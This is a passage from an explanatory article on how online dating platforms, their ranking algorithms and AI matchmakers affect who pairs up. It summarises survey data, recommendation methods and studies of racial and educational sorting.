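# How Dating Algorithms, AI Matchmakers and AI Companions Affect Who Pairs Up and Who Stays Together

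## How do couples meet now, and where does AI come in?

Online dating is the use of websites and apps to look for a romantic or sexual partner. Earlier commercial ways to meet included newspaper personal ads and video dating services. Match.com and similar sites brought the business to the web in the 1990s, and apps such as Grindr (2009) and Tinder (2012) brought it to phones. The software behind these services now ranks profiles, picks candidates and drafts messages. Companion chatbots act as the partner themselves. The term AI intermediary covers software that ranks or selects potential partners, writes or speaks between them, or takes the place of one of them.

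Partners usually share a home and an income, and often raise children together. If software changes who pairs with whom, or how many people pair up at all, it can also change the gaps between households and how much social groups mix. Judging whether it has done so requires knowing how many couples now meet online, what kind of software brought them together, and how researchers separate its effects from other changes over the same decades.

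### From friends to the internet

The best evidence for the United States comes from How Couples Meet and Stay Together, a survey project led by the Stanford sociologist Michael Rosenfeld. He and his colleagues ask a nationally representative sample of adults to write the story of how they met their partner, and code each story by hand. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) pooled about 5,400 answers about heterosexual couples from the 2009 and 2017 surveys and arranged them by the year the couple met.

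| How the couple met | Met in 1995 | Met in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |
| Through or as coworkers | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| In primary or secondary school | 10% | 5% |
| In college | 9% | 4% |
| Through or as neighbors | 8% | 3% |
| In church | 7% | 4% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one couple's story can be coded under several ways of meeting. This also explains the surprising rise of bars and restaurants, which comes entirely from couples who found each other online and then met in person there.

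The share of couples meeting online rose quickly after the first popular web browsers appeared in the mid-1990s, leveled out at around 22% between 2005 and 2010, and climbed again as smartphones spread. Phone apps account for at least half of the growth after 2010. Around 2013, meeting online passed meeting through friends as the most common way for couples to meet. People looking for same-sex partners moved online much earlier, since they have fewer potential partners around them. About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online, similar to the level in 2009.

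In the 2017 survey, 89.5% of the heterosexual couples who met online had been strangers beforehand, up from 81% in 2009. A friend or other third person had brought together only 3.7%. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this disintermediation, the removal of the human go-between. A company with a database is now the go-between, replacing the mother or friend who used to vouch for both sides.

The share of couples who have met online since 2017 is less certain than headlines suggest. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023), the project's data page, lists follow-ups in 2020 and in March and April 2022, and nothing later. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) combines all the waves and puts the online share of heterosexual couples at over 40% by 2021. *What If Smartphones Aren’t Killing Romance — but Saving It?* (Follett,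 2026) cites Rosenfeld's own updated graph for a figure above 50% in the same year. Both figures come from the same project. The 2022 wave had 1,722 respondents, all first questioned in 2017, so its data on couples who met in 2021 come only from the minority who had found someone new. With so few cases, the choice of smoothing method can move the end of the trend line by several percentage points. The pandemic had also closed many of the places where people meet offline. The data support only a rough estimate for 2021, somewhere between 40% and a little over 50%.

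A larger figure, 61% of couples in 2024, also circulates. *New Study*, an article on Daily Citizen, a site run by the Christian organization Focus on the Family, gives this figure, refers readers to an animated video and credits its image to "Data is Beautiful" on YouTube. Relevant's *Turns Out Almost Everyone Will Now Meet Their Spouse Online* gives 60% for the same year and credits an animated chart that James Eagle posted on LinkedIn. Neither article names a survey from 2024, and the Stanford project did not run one that year. Even The Pudding's *A love story* (2026), a detailed visual analysis of the Stanford data, stops at the 2022 wave. The 61% may be roughly right, but it should not serve as evidence because nobody has shown where it comes from.

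In most other countries, a smaller share of couples meet online. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, surveyed people in 50 countries in 2024. Of the 6,646 respondents with a partner, 16% had met that partner online. Among couples formed since 2010 the share was 21%, with 8% in Ghana and 48% in Poland. For 2023 alone, it was 29% across all countries and 50% in the United States. The American figure fits the Stanford trend but is based on very few people, because the survey averaged about 130 partnered respondents per country and only a handful of them can have started a relationship in any given year. The survey also recruited through online panels, which miss people without internet access. Nearly all of those people met their partners offline, so the true shares in poorer countries are probably even lower.

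The share of couples who met through apps is also much higher among new couples than among all couples, since most existing couples met before the apps arrived. In a YouGov survey of 1,882 Britons in July 2026, apps accounted for around one in nine current or most recent relationships, according to Global Dating Insights' *YouGov* (2026). Work and mutual friends still each accounted for more.

### What "met online" includes

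Couples counted as having met online were not all matched by algorithms. Rosenfeld's team counted a couple as having met online if their first contact was on Facebook, or if a friend forwarded a dating profile. One woman in the survey met her partner after his then girlfriend invited her to join his Facebook group. Stanford News' *Meeting online has become the most popular way U.S. couples connect* (2019) announced that "algorithms, and not friends and family, are now the go-to matchmaker," but the team's 2019 results do not show that. Kowal and colleagues offered only two answers, "online" and "in a traditional way", so their online group also includes couples who met on any social network.

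Rosenfeld told The Atlantic that 25% to 30% of people meet on dating apps and that the share has hardly changed since 2017, as reported in Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*. The Knot's *Where Do Most People Meet Their Spouse?* reports similar results from a commercial survey, in which nearly 30% of engaged couples had met on an app, with little change over three years. If Rosenfeld is right, most of the growth in meeting online since 2017 came from social media and other sites whose main business is not matchmaking.

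This weakens every comparison between "online" and "offline" couples. Suppose that meeting on a dating app raised a couple's risk of breaking up by four percentage points, and that meeting on Instagram made no difference. If app couples make up half of the online group, a survey will show a gap of only two points. Researchers can also wrongly attribute to dating apps an effect that occurs only among couples who met on social media. The online category has also changed over time. A couple who met online in 2003 probably filled in long profiles on a desktop computer, while a couple who met in 2021 may have swiped on photographs.

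The category also doesn't cover how couples used software after first contact. For example, two coworkers who had a chatbot write their early messages to each other count as an offline couple.

### Four kinds of intermediary

Questionnaire websites came first. eHarmony asked new users 258 questions, and OkCupid users could answer thousands. The sites suggested matches based on these answers, browsing behavior or both, and many also let users search the database themselves. Swipe apps such as Tinder, Hinge and Bumble dropped most of this. A user makes a profile in minutes, sees one nearby person at a time, mostly through photographs, and swipes right for yes or left for no. Two people can typically talk only after one has shown interest in the other.

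*What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) compares these generations by the size of the dating pool, the search cost (the time, money and effort of finding and assessing a possible partner) and the noise in the information about each candidate. Compared with offline dating, the questionnaire sites enlarged the pool, lowered the search cost and reduced the noise. Swipe apps enlarged the pool and lowered the search cost further, but users probably learn less about a stranger from a few photographs than from a long profile.

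An AI dating agent is a system that searches, screens, writes or arranges dates for a user with some independence. Follett lists Keeper, Known and Overtone among the new AI matchmaking services, and reports that Bumble planned to replace swiping with AI matchmaking in selected markets during 2026. These products vary in how independently they act, and some are closer to recommendation engines than to agents. Keeper advertises that one in ten first dates leads to marriage, but this is the company's own claim about its customers. An agent could push the user's search cost close to zero. Whether it also reduces noise depends on how well it can judge people, and on whether the text it reads has been polished by the other person's agent.

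AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, do not fit this scheme because they do not introduce people to each other. If they affect how many couples form, they do so by making it more or less attractive to stay single, or by changing how people behave when they look for a partner.

Nearly all the long-run evidence is about dating websites and swipe apps. It applies to AI agents only to the extent that they change the same things, and it hardly applies to AI companions without further argument.

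### Telling the platform's effect from its users

Couples who met on an app would break up more often than couples who met at work even if the app had no effect on them, because app users tend to be younger and young couples split up more often wherever they met. In January 2026, 51% of American adults under 30 had used a dating site or app at some point, against 20% of those aged 50 or older, according to the polling firm SSRS (2026). Use also falls with age among single people. The Marquette Law School Poll's *Adults born before 1960 are the most trustful of other people* (2026) reported that 72% of single adults never use dating apps, ranging from 61% of those under 30 to 93% of those aged 70 and over.

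Selection means that the people who use a dating platform already differ from those who do not. Researchers can measure age and adjust for it, but it is harder to adjust for differences that no survey recorded, such as how badly someone wants to settle down.

Fixed effects deal with part of the problem by comparing the same place or person at different times. Ershov and colleagues studied American counties. A county with many single people will have heavy app use and few weddings, even if the apps don't reduce marriage. With county fixed effects, the researchers test whether marriages in a county changed in the years when its app use changed. This removes the influence of anything constant about the county, including its religious character and its usual surplus of singles. Year fixed effects remove the influence of anything that affected all counties at once, such as a national recession.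 Neither removes the influence of local changes, such as a factory closing, which may lead residents both to spend more time on dating apps and to put off marrying.

For that, researchers look for an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation in platform use that affects the outcome only through that use. Ershov and colleagues used dating platform activity in counties between 20 and 100 kilometers away. They reasoned that because dating apps show users people from a wide radius, an app becomes more useful to locals when people in nearby counties join, so more locals sign up. Activity in those counties should not affect the local divorce rate in any other way. They left out counties within 20 kilometers because counties that close have too much else in common.

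Ershov and colleagues say that their method relies on strong assumptions. They checked it by replacing the neighboring counties with randomly chosen ones, and the effect vanished, as it should. But a random county far away would not share a regional slump either, so the check cannot rule out a slump as the cause. People also date and marry across county lines, so app use in neighboring counties can affect local marriages directly, for example by taking a partner away from someone who has never installed an app.

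### One dater's gain, another's loss

Even a perfect experiment on users can mislead researchers about an app's effect on the whole population. Suppose a town has 100 single men and 100 single women, and 40 couples form each year. A researcher picks 50 of the men at random and gives them an app that shows them to the women first. Over the next year, 30 of these men find a partner, but only 10 of the other 50 do. Because the researcher picked the men at random, selection doesn't explain why app users were three times as likely to pair up. But the town still has 40 new couples. Without the app, about 20 men in each group would have found a partner, so the users' 10 extra matches came at the expense of the other men.

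Real dating markets are less rigid than this. An app can create couples who would never have met, most likely among people with few potential partners nearby, such as gay men and lesbians. It can also reduce the total number of couples. When Ershov and colleagues simulated a dating market, easier searching made it more worthwhile to take part but reduced the share of participants who matched, because people kept looking. A larger pool also lowered each user's chance of a match. So daters may have good reason to value the app even though fewer of them end up in couples.

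Tinder's arrival at American colleges shows that a dating app can affect people outside the group a study follows. Tinder first promoted itself through fraternities and sororities, so Büyükeren and colleagues compared their members with other students at the same college in the same semester, before and after the launch, using a health survey of about 1.1 million students. They found no change in the share of members living with a partner, relative to other students. But the other students could also use the app or meet people who did. When the researchers compared whole colleges, they found that students outside fraternities and sororities had become more likely to live with a partner where those organizations were large, which a study of members alone would have missed. They judged these spillovers modest because their main estimates held when they limited the comparison students to those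 on campuses with almost no fraternity life.

County data avoid this difficulty by counting all marriages and divorces, whether or not the people involved ever used an app. But county totals cannot show which residents gained and which lost.

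## How does a dating platform decide who sees whom?

A dating app in a large city may have thousands of profiles that seem to suit a user, but the user will look at perhaps a few dozen a day. To choose which ones to show, the platform removes everyone the user's filters rule out, predicts how the user and each remaining candidate would respond to each other, and then ranks the candidates by some combination of those predictions.

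### Filters and predictions

Free accounts usually let users set a maximum distance and the gender they are looking for. Race and education filters vary more by platform. Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, checked eleven American platforms in 2022. Tinder had neither filter. OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and Zoosk offered both for free, while Bumble, Match.com and eHarmony kept both for paying subscribers. Hinge offered the race filter for free but charged for the education filter. A woman who filters for college graduates will never see an electrician without a degree, even if she would have liked him. Filters also seem to affect who ends up together, at least among people with strong same-race preferences.

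Among the people who pass the filters, the platform has to guess who will like whom. It can do this from past behavior, without knowing the reasons. In *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015) used data from a large Chinese dating site. They treated two users as similar in taste if they had messaged the same people, and as similar in attractiveness if the same people had messaged them. If Anna and Beth have messaged many of the same men, another man Beth messaged is a good suggestion for Anna if she hasn't seen him. A system like this also picks up tastes that users would never enter in a filter or admit to.

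CoupLink, a Japanese app with over 1.5 million cumulative users, has let economists describe its live system in unusual detail. Men send most of the first likes there. As Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, explain, the software estimates four probabilities for each possible pair:

- that the man will use the recommendation feature the next day
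- that he will like the woman if the app shows her to him
- that she will log in within a week
- that she will like him back

The company retrains the models every day on registration details and usage logs. Given one profile that a man liked and one that he skipped, the second model scores the liked profile higher about 91% of the time. The figure for predicting the woman's answer is 80%. Both results are good, but they measure the prediction of taps on a screen and give little indication of whether two people would get along.

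### Scoring both answers

A suggestion on a dating platform fails if either person says no, so a reciprocal recommender predicts how interested each person will be in the other. The survey *Beyond Personalization* (2019) names RECON as the first system to do this for online dating. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (2022) describes the usual design, in which the software scores each person's predicted interest from 0 to 1 and then combines the two scores into one.

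Suppose a man has a 0.6 probability of liking Clara's profile, but she has only a 0.05 probability of liking his. With Julia, both probabilities are 0.3. The chance of a mutual like is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 with Clara and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with Julia. A platform that ranks by his taste alone would show him Clara first, but one that ranks by the chance of a mutual like would show him Julia first, because a match with her is three times as likely.

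If Clara turns down nearly everyone because she has so many admirers, and Julia is about as popular as he is, the system has steered him towards someone of similar popularity without being programmed to do so. This effect depends on popular users being choosy. A popular woman who likes most men back will score well with all of them and can top everyone's list.

The ranking also depends on the formula that combines the two scores. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, lists several, including the ordinary average. The average is 0.325 for Clara and 0.3 for Julia, which puts Clara back on top even though a match with her is very unlikely.

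Sekiya and colleagues simulated the difference using CoupLink data on about 8,000 men and 5,000 women. When they ranked women only by how likely each man was to like them, women received an average of 5.4 likes a day and men got 0.04 mutual likes a day. When they ranked by the product of all four probabilities, women's likes fell to 3.7 a day, but men's mutual likes tripled to 0.12.

### The Gale-Shapley algorithm

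A ranking determines whom people see, but who ends up with whom also depends on other people's choices, since a person who pairs up is no longer available to others. Economists often analyze this with an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It produces a stable matching, in which no man and woman would both prefer each other to their own partners.

In the first round, every man proposes to the woman he likes best. Each woman provisionally keeps the best offer she has and rejects the others. Every rejected man then proposes to the next woman on his list, and a woman can drop the man she is holding if someone she prefers asks. The rounds continue until no unattached man has anyone left to ask. The women can propose instead, which sometimes leads to different couples.

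Take three men and three women. Adam and Dana have doctorates, Ben and Eva have college degrees, and Carl and Fay left school at 18. Suppose first that everyone wants the most educated partner possible. Such preferences are called vertical, meaning people agree on who is desirable and compete for the same partners.

1. All three men propose to Dana. She keeps Adam.
2. Ben and Carl propose to Eva. She keeps Ben.
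3. Carl proposes to Fay, who accepts because nobody else has asked.

The highest-ranked man is now with the highest-ranked woman, and so on down the list. The couples match perfectly on education, although nobody wanted a similar partner. Carl would have preferred Dana or Eva, but each prefers the man she has.

Now suppose everyone wants a partner with the same education as their own. These are horizontal preferences, which differ from person to person. Adam proposes to Dana, Ben to Eva and Carl to Fay. All three women accept, and the algorithm stops after one round with everyone paired with their first choice.

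Both cases produce the same couples, so researchers cannot tell from marriage records alone whether people seek partners of higher status or partners like themselves. They also need to see whom people approached, including those who turned them down.

### Preferences or meeting places?

Dating sites record which profiles a user opens and whether the user then writes to their owners. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, used three and a half months of these records from an American site in 2003. They studied 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego, leaving out users who wanted something casual. They took each email as a sign that the recipient was above the sender's minimum standard. They analyzed several hundred thousand decisions about whether to email a profile's owner, and estimated how much men and women cared about age, looks, income,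 education, race and other traits.

This method would give wrong results if people avoided writing to those they thought were out of their league. The researchers had students rate the users' photos and found no sign of this. Even the users rated least attractive wrote more often to people with higher-rated photos.

They then ran the Gale-Shapley algorithm on the estimated preferences in 100 simulations and compared the predicted couples with the real ones. They counted two people as a real match if both had sent contact details or a phrase such as "let's meet". These matches were a fair test of the predictions because the researchers had estimated preferences only from first emails, and just 4.3% of men's first emails led to a match.

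Hitsch and colleagues relied on a result by the economist Hiroyuki Adachi to justify using Gale and Shapley's algorithm, even though nobody on the site was running it. When searching takes almost no time or effort, people can hold out for the best partner who would accept them, and the couples who form are the stable ones the algorithm would produce.

The table shows how strongly partners resembled each other, where 0 means their traits were unrelated and 1 means they were perfectly correlated. For the marriage predictions, the researchers reweighted the site's users to resemble the adult population of the two cities.

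| Trait | Matches on the site | Predicted matches | Marriages | Predicted marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Years of education | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The model's predictions for the site are close except on looks, for which the data were limited because only a minority of users had posted a photo. The model contains no schools, offices or neighborhoods, so all the sorting it produces comes from preferences. These were mostly horizontal, meaning that users preferred partners similar to themselves. When the researchers removed this preference and kept the vertical ones, the predicted correlation between spouses fell from 0.73 to 0.09 for age and from 0.19 to 0.06 for education. The model paired 43% of Black men with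 Black women, compared with 72% in the census, and that share fell to 9% when the researchers removed same-race preferences.

Because tastes differed, competition for partners was mild. With around 1,500 people on each side, the average man's predicted partner was about 36 places below his first choice, and the average woman's was about 28 places below hers. If everyone had agreed on the ranking, the average would have been 750 places down.

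The large gap in education, 0.19 against 0.60, seems to come from where people meet. People spend years in classrooms and workplaces with others of similar schooling, and many find a partner there. Hitsch and colleagues inferred that educational sorting could decline if online dating became common.

The gap has another possible explanation, however. The model includes a random term for each pair, covering whatever the researchers couldn't explain about a user's choice. If this term represents real attraction, such as a liking for someone's sense of humor, the prediction of 0.19 stands. If it represents careless clicks that people would correct before marrying, it should be removed from the model. The prediction for education then rises to 0.53, nearly the real figure, but the prediction for income becomes much too high, at 0.33. The researchers cannot tell from the data which interpretation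 is right. The study therefore shows that preferences alone can produce substantial sorting, but not how much of the sorting in actual marriages is due to meeting places. Later research gives meeting places a larger role. Hwang and colleagues cite a British speed-dating study in which the people present at an event often mattered more than what participants preferred, and a 2025 model in which the difficulty of meeting others is central to same-race marriage in the United States.

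The site also did very little to steer users, who searched a database and wrote to whomever they liked. On an app that chooses which profiles users see, the couples who form may differ more from the stable matches, depending on how the app ranks profiles.

### What companies say about their systems

Most platforms disclose little about how they choose whom to show. *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) notes that Hinge claims to use the Gale-Shapley algorithm, while Tinder and Bumble give only general descriptions. On an app, such an algorithm would determine who appears in whose recommendations, and users would still decide for themselves.

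In January 2024, TikTok users accused Hinge of hiding attractive people from those who didn't pay. Ventresca (2024) reported in Fortune that Hinge's chief executive at the time, Justin McLeod, denied that the app had an "attractiveness score". This may well be true, but an app can keep popular people away from less popular ones without scoring anybody's looks, simply by multiplying two predicted likes, as in the example of Clara and Julia.

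Hinge replaced its matching algorithm in March 2025. The New York Times article *You don't need to swipe right. AI is transforming dating apps* (Tan, 2025) reports that Hinge used generative AI to learn more about users' preferences, and that an executive at its parent company, Match Group, said this had raised the number of matches by 15%. Match Group's announcement, *Tinder Transformation Advances, Hinge Grows Revenue 25% Year-Over-Year* (2025), attributes a 15% increase in "matches and contact exchanges" to the new algorithm. Better predictions would have this effect, but so would showing people more candidates who like almost everyone, and we can't tell the two apart from the figure alone.

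Tinder has gone further with a feature called Chemistry. Match Group told investors in late 2025 that it uses deep learning and, with the user's permission, the photos on their phone to pick a few profiles a day. Tinder introduced it in New Zealand and Australia and has since extended it to the United States and Canada, according to eWeek's *Tinder’s Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches*. A short list gives the software more influence, because someone who sees only three profiles can't make up for a poor ranking by swiping through 200.

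A match on these apps is a mutual like, which usually only lets two people write to each other. It doesn't show whether they wrote, met or wanted to meet again. People with several matches also have to divide their attention among them. Sekiya and colleagues account for this by assuming that a woman can pursue only one of the day's matches, so if she can expect three, each counts as about a third of a match.

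For two weeks in January 2026, the dating app CoupLink used a variant of the Gale-Shapley algorithm in the Tokyo region that limited the expected number of mutual likes for any one woman. Compared with the regions around Osaka and Nagoya, women received more likes, but messages did not increase and may have fallen slightly. The researchers treat their significance tests as suggestive because they had only two areas to compare.

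Match Group has begun to report on what happens after users match. Its *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations* (2026) reports a 4% rise over the year in a measure of conversations on Tinder. This measure is closer to what users want than a count of matches, but it doesn't show whether they form relationships.

### Does a platform gain from bad matches?

When two users fall in love and delete the app, the platform loses two customers. Tan reports that the 20% of Match Group's users who pay bring in 97% of its revenue, and that most dating app subscriptions cost around $30 a month. If better matching brought two subscribers together after three months instead of six, the company would lose about $180 in subscription fees.

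Gieselmann models this with a monopoly platform that earns money, through fees or advertising, for as long as people search. Users in the model all agree on who is more desirable, so the ideal system would introduce everyone to their equal at once, and everyone would then leave. If the platform cannot charge high enough fees, it earns more by often introducing highly ranked users to lower-ranked ones. The highly ranked users say no, and both sides keep searching. More data lets the platform do this more precisely.

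One objection is that a platform could, in principle, capture a match's full value to the customer by charging a large upfront fee and delivering a good match immediately. Gieselmann answers that people dislike paying upfront but tolerate advertising. Many also overestimate their own appeal, so they expect a short search and underestimate how much they will end up paying in monthly fees.

Competition should weaken the incentive, because a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. Yue Wu and V. Padmanabhan found this in their model, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*. They say they are not accusing companies of deliberately supplying poor technology. Their closest thing to direct evidence comes from the recruiting industry, where a senior executive told them that his firm's matching technology satisfied clients faster than the sales team could replace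 them, so the firm tried out a less effective version.

Dating companies reply that they want users to succeed. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, has said that he focuses on match rates, exchanges of contact details and inferred meetings in person, according to a summary of an earnings call in Investment Wiki's *Match Group:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*. Companies also have a business reason to help users succeed. Happy couples tell their single friends, and a platform that gave users too few matches would probably lose money as frustrated users quit. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) found that people with few matches on a large Japanese dating platform were much more likely to be gone the following month, and that the first few matches made the most difference. Tan adds that Match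 Group lost 5% of its paying subscribers in a year and Bumble 9%, as satisfaction with the apps fell sharply.

A user can get enough matches to stay subscribed without finding a partner. Kishimoto and colleagues designed a ranking that maximizes retention, which they call the ultimate goal of most platforms. In a simulation with artificial users, it kept more people on the platform than a ranking that maximized matches, but produced only about 70% as many matches. In their tests on real data, they counted users as retained if they logged in again the next month. By this measure, losing a man who found a girlfriend is as much a failure as losing one who gave up. A company that adopted the measure could work against lasting couples without intending to.

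Keeping users on a platform doesn't always conflict with matching them well. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) moved neglected job seekers up in recruiters' lists on a Japanese job platform. Slightly fewer of these job seekers left, though the difference could be due to chance, and there was no sign that matches fell.

*Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) shows in a model that a dating platform can succeed by offering fewer candidates at a higher price. Its customers have less choice, but they also face fewer rivals for each person they see. A short list of candidates therefore does not prove that a platform is holding something back.

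The evidence suggests that dating companies improve what they can count and profit from, and that most of what they count happens before a relationship starts. None of it shows the more serious problem of a company withholding good matches on purpose.

Wu and Padmanabhan suggest charging a commission, or a larger upfront fee for a longer period. The AI matchmaking service Known charges $25 for each date instead of a subscription. Its co-founder Celeste Amadon told Tan that this is a better incentive to get people out on dates. That is true, but Known still earns ten times as much from a customer who needs ten first dates as from one who needs only one. A woman in Tan's article paid for a date through Known, talked with the man for two hours and exchanged numbers with him. He never arranged a second date, and Known would have earned nothing extra if he had.

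## Have dating platforms made couples more alike or more mixed?

Most people's friends share their race, so people who meet partners through friends tend to meet partners of their own race. *The Strength of Absent Ties* (Hergovich and Ortega, 2017) cites a survey in which white Americans' social networks were 91% white, Black Americans' 83% Black and Latinos' 64% Latino. Dating platforms introduce people to strangers outside these circles, which could produce more mixed couples. But they also make it easier to find a specific kind of partner, and many users want someone like themselves.

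### Ties between strangers

Hergovich and Ortega built a model of what happens to marriage when strangers of different races start to meet. Everyone in the model has two traits, such as education and political views, and wants the partner whose traits are closest to their own. Race affects only the chance that two people know each other, which is higher if they are the same race. People can marry only someone they know, and the resulting marriages are stable in Gale and Shapley's sense.

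Suppose there are two races of 100 people each, and everyone knows everyone of their own race and nobody else. All marriages are then within a race, even though nobody cares about race. Now suppose a dating site gives each person one acquaintance of the other race on average, and people can also marry a friend of a friend. One such acquaintance connects a person to everyone of the other race, because the acquaintance knows them all. Hergovich and Ortega find that integration is complete at about this point, so a few new ties can have a large effect.

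A new tie can also reduce mixing, though this is rare in the model. If it brings together two people who would otherwise each have married someone of another race, one mixed marriage may replace two.

Hergovich and Ortega's prediction assumes that people have no racial preferences, but Hitsch and colleagues found strong ones on the American site they studied. Hergovich and Ortega say their main result requires only that online daters meet at least one partner from outside their circle. They also say that many sites suggest partners at random, but a platform that ranks profiles by predicted likes will show fewer people of other races to users who tend to pass over them.

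To test the prediction, Hergovich and Ortega used the spread of broadband across American states between 2000 and 2016 as a stand-in for online dating. After adjusting for each state's racial diversity and other differences, they found that more broadband was associated with a higher probability of being in an interracial marriage three years later. They also note that the share of Black Americans marrying someone of another race rose from 5% in 1980 to 18% in 2015, while the Black share of the population hardly changed.

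Neither finding isolates the effect of dating sites. Broadband also brought social media and online games, where strangers can meet, and it changed how people look for jobs and where they can work. Interracial marriage had been increasing since 1970, long before Match.com launched.

### Couples who met online and offline

A more direct approach is to ask couples how they met. The sociologist Reuben Thomas did this for the United States in *Online exogamy reconsidered* (2020), and Gina Potarca did it for the United States and Germany in *Does the internet affect assortative mating?* (2017). Hwang and colleagues summarize both papers as evidence that online dating has contributed to the rise in mixed couples. Hergovich and Ortega quote an estimate from an early version of Thomas's paper that American couples who met online since 1996 were 6% to 7% more likely to be interracial than couples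 who met offline. Thomas adjusted for the diversity of the places where the couples lived, which matters because big cities have both more online dating and more racial diversity.

However, Rosenfeld and Thomas found in 2012 that interracial couples were equally likely to have met online and offline, according to Ershov and colleagues. That was before swipe apps, so the gap between online and offline couples may be recent.

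These comparisons are subject to selection bias. Someone who is open to a partner of another race has more to gain from a large pool of strangers, so they may go online for that reason and might have ended up in a mixed couple anyway. The online group also includes couples who met on social media or in games, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of dating platforms.

Online dating can reduce sorting by one trait while increasing it by another. In *Effect of online dating on assortative mating*, Lee (2016) used data from a private dating platform in South Korea. Hwang and colleagues report that the platform reduced sorting by occupation and geographic distance but increased it by education and other demographic characteristics. Hitsch and colleagues had expected sorting by education to fall once people met outside classrooms and offices. But a platform can bring it back by showing education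 on profiles. Ershov and colleagues point out that Bumble shows a person's education and job next to their name and photo.

### Eleven platforms and 766,000 marriages

Hwang and colleagues looked at all new marriages in places where a platform was becoming popular, instead of comparing couples who met online with couples who met offline. Their data came from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau, and covered 766,074 people who had married between 2008 and 2018 at ages 20 to 50. Of these, 87.7% had a spouse of the same race or ethnicity. The share was 91% among white respondents, 76% among Hispanic respondents and 48% among American Indians and Alaska Natives. Only 44.2% of the full sample had a spouse with the same level of education, measured in five levels.

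The survey has no question about how couples met, and companies do not publish their user numbers by state. The researchers therefore measured yearly Google searches per person in each state for each of eleven dating platforms. They describe this as a measure of public attention, not use. It does seem to have some connection to use, since states with many searches for Tinder in 2013 also spent more on dating apps in 2024.

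They then tested whether same-race marriage fell faster in a state when a platform became more popular there. With state and year fixed effects, the estimates depend on local changes in popularity, some of which were probably caused by local marketing. Hinge was based in Washington, DC, and advertised there first, while Tinder targeted college students and became most popular in Massachusetts. The researchers also adjusted for each state's racial make-up, age structure, sex ratio and share of college graduates, and for residents' average scores on tests of racial attitudes.

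The table shows their estimates for a one-standard-deviation rise in a platform's popularity. A standard deviation measures how much that popularity typically varies across states and years.

| Platform | Race filter in 2022 | Change in share of same-race marriages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | None | −0.9 |
| eHarmony | Paid | −0.4 |
| Plenty of Fish | Free | −0.2 |
| Black People Meet | Free | −0.2 |
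| OkCupid | Free | 0.0 |
| Hinge | Free | 0.0 |
| MeetMe | None | 0.0 |
| Coffee Meets Bagel | Free | 0.0 |
| Bumble | Paid | +0.2 |
| Match.com | Paid | +0.5 |
| Zoosk | Free | +0.5 |

Only the figures for Tinder, eHarmony, Match.com and Zoosk are statistically distinguishable from zero. Tinder's figure is significant only at the lenient 10% level when the model includes all eleven platforms, but at the usual 5% level when it includes Tinder alone.

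Tinder's estimate still held up best. It was about the same when the researchers used only the years around the app's launch. Because people usually date for a while before they marry, the researchers also tested each platform's average popularity over the two years before the wedding. With that measure, Tinder's estimate grew to −1.5 points, Zoosk's shrank to almost nothing, and those for eHarmony and Match.com became too uncertain to rely on.

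Before Tinder's full version launched in 2013, same-race marriage had followed a similar trend in the 13 states where Tinder became most popular and in other states. Afterwards it fell in those 13 states relative to the others, most clearly one year after the launch. That is rather early for an effect of Tinder. Ershov and colleagues cite a survey in which the median American couple took one to two years to marry, so few people who met on Tinder in 2013 would have been married by 2014.

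Hwang and colleagues point out that 0.9 points is nearly 30% of the three-point fall in same-race marriage between 2008 and 2018. This does not mean that Tinder caused 30% of the fall, because the 0.9 points is the estimate for a one-standard-deviation increase, and Tinder may have grown by more or less than that in a typical state. The year fixed effects also remove the app's nationwide growth, so the study cannot measure the effect of that growth.

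The effect may be larger for some groups. Among Black respondents born between 1971 and 1991, the same rise in Tinder's popularity was associated with a 5.4-point fall in same-race marriage. But the estimated fall shrinks to 2.2 points, and is no longer distinguishable from zero, when the model leaves out the other ten platforms. Because the estimate depends so much on the choice of model, it needs to be confirmed in other data.

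Dating platforms had little effect on whether people married someone with the same level of education. Coffee Meets Bagel was the only platform whose popularity clearly made a difference, and a one-standard-deviation increase in its popularity reduced the share of these marriages by 0.4 points. Tinder also seemed to reduce the share when the researchers looked at it alone, but this effect disappeared once they accounted for the other platforms.

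The study produced 22 main estimates, covering two outcomes for each of eleven platforms. About two would pass the 10% significance test by chance, and five did. So there is probably a real pattern, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the results for any single platform other than Tinder.

### Do race filters keep people apart?

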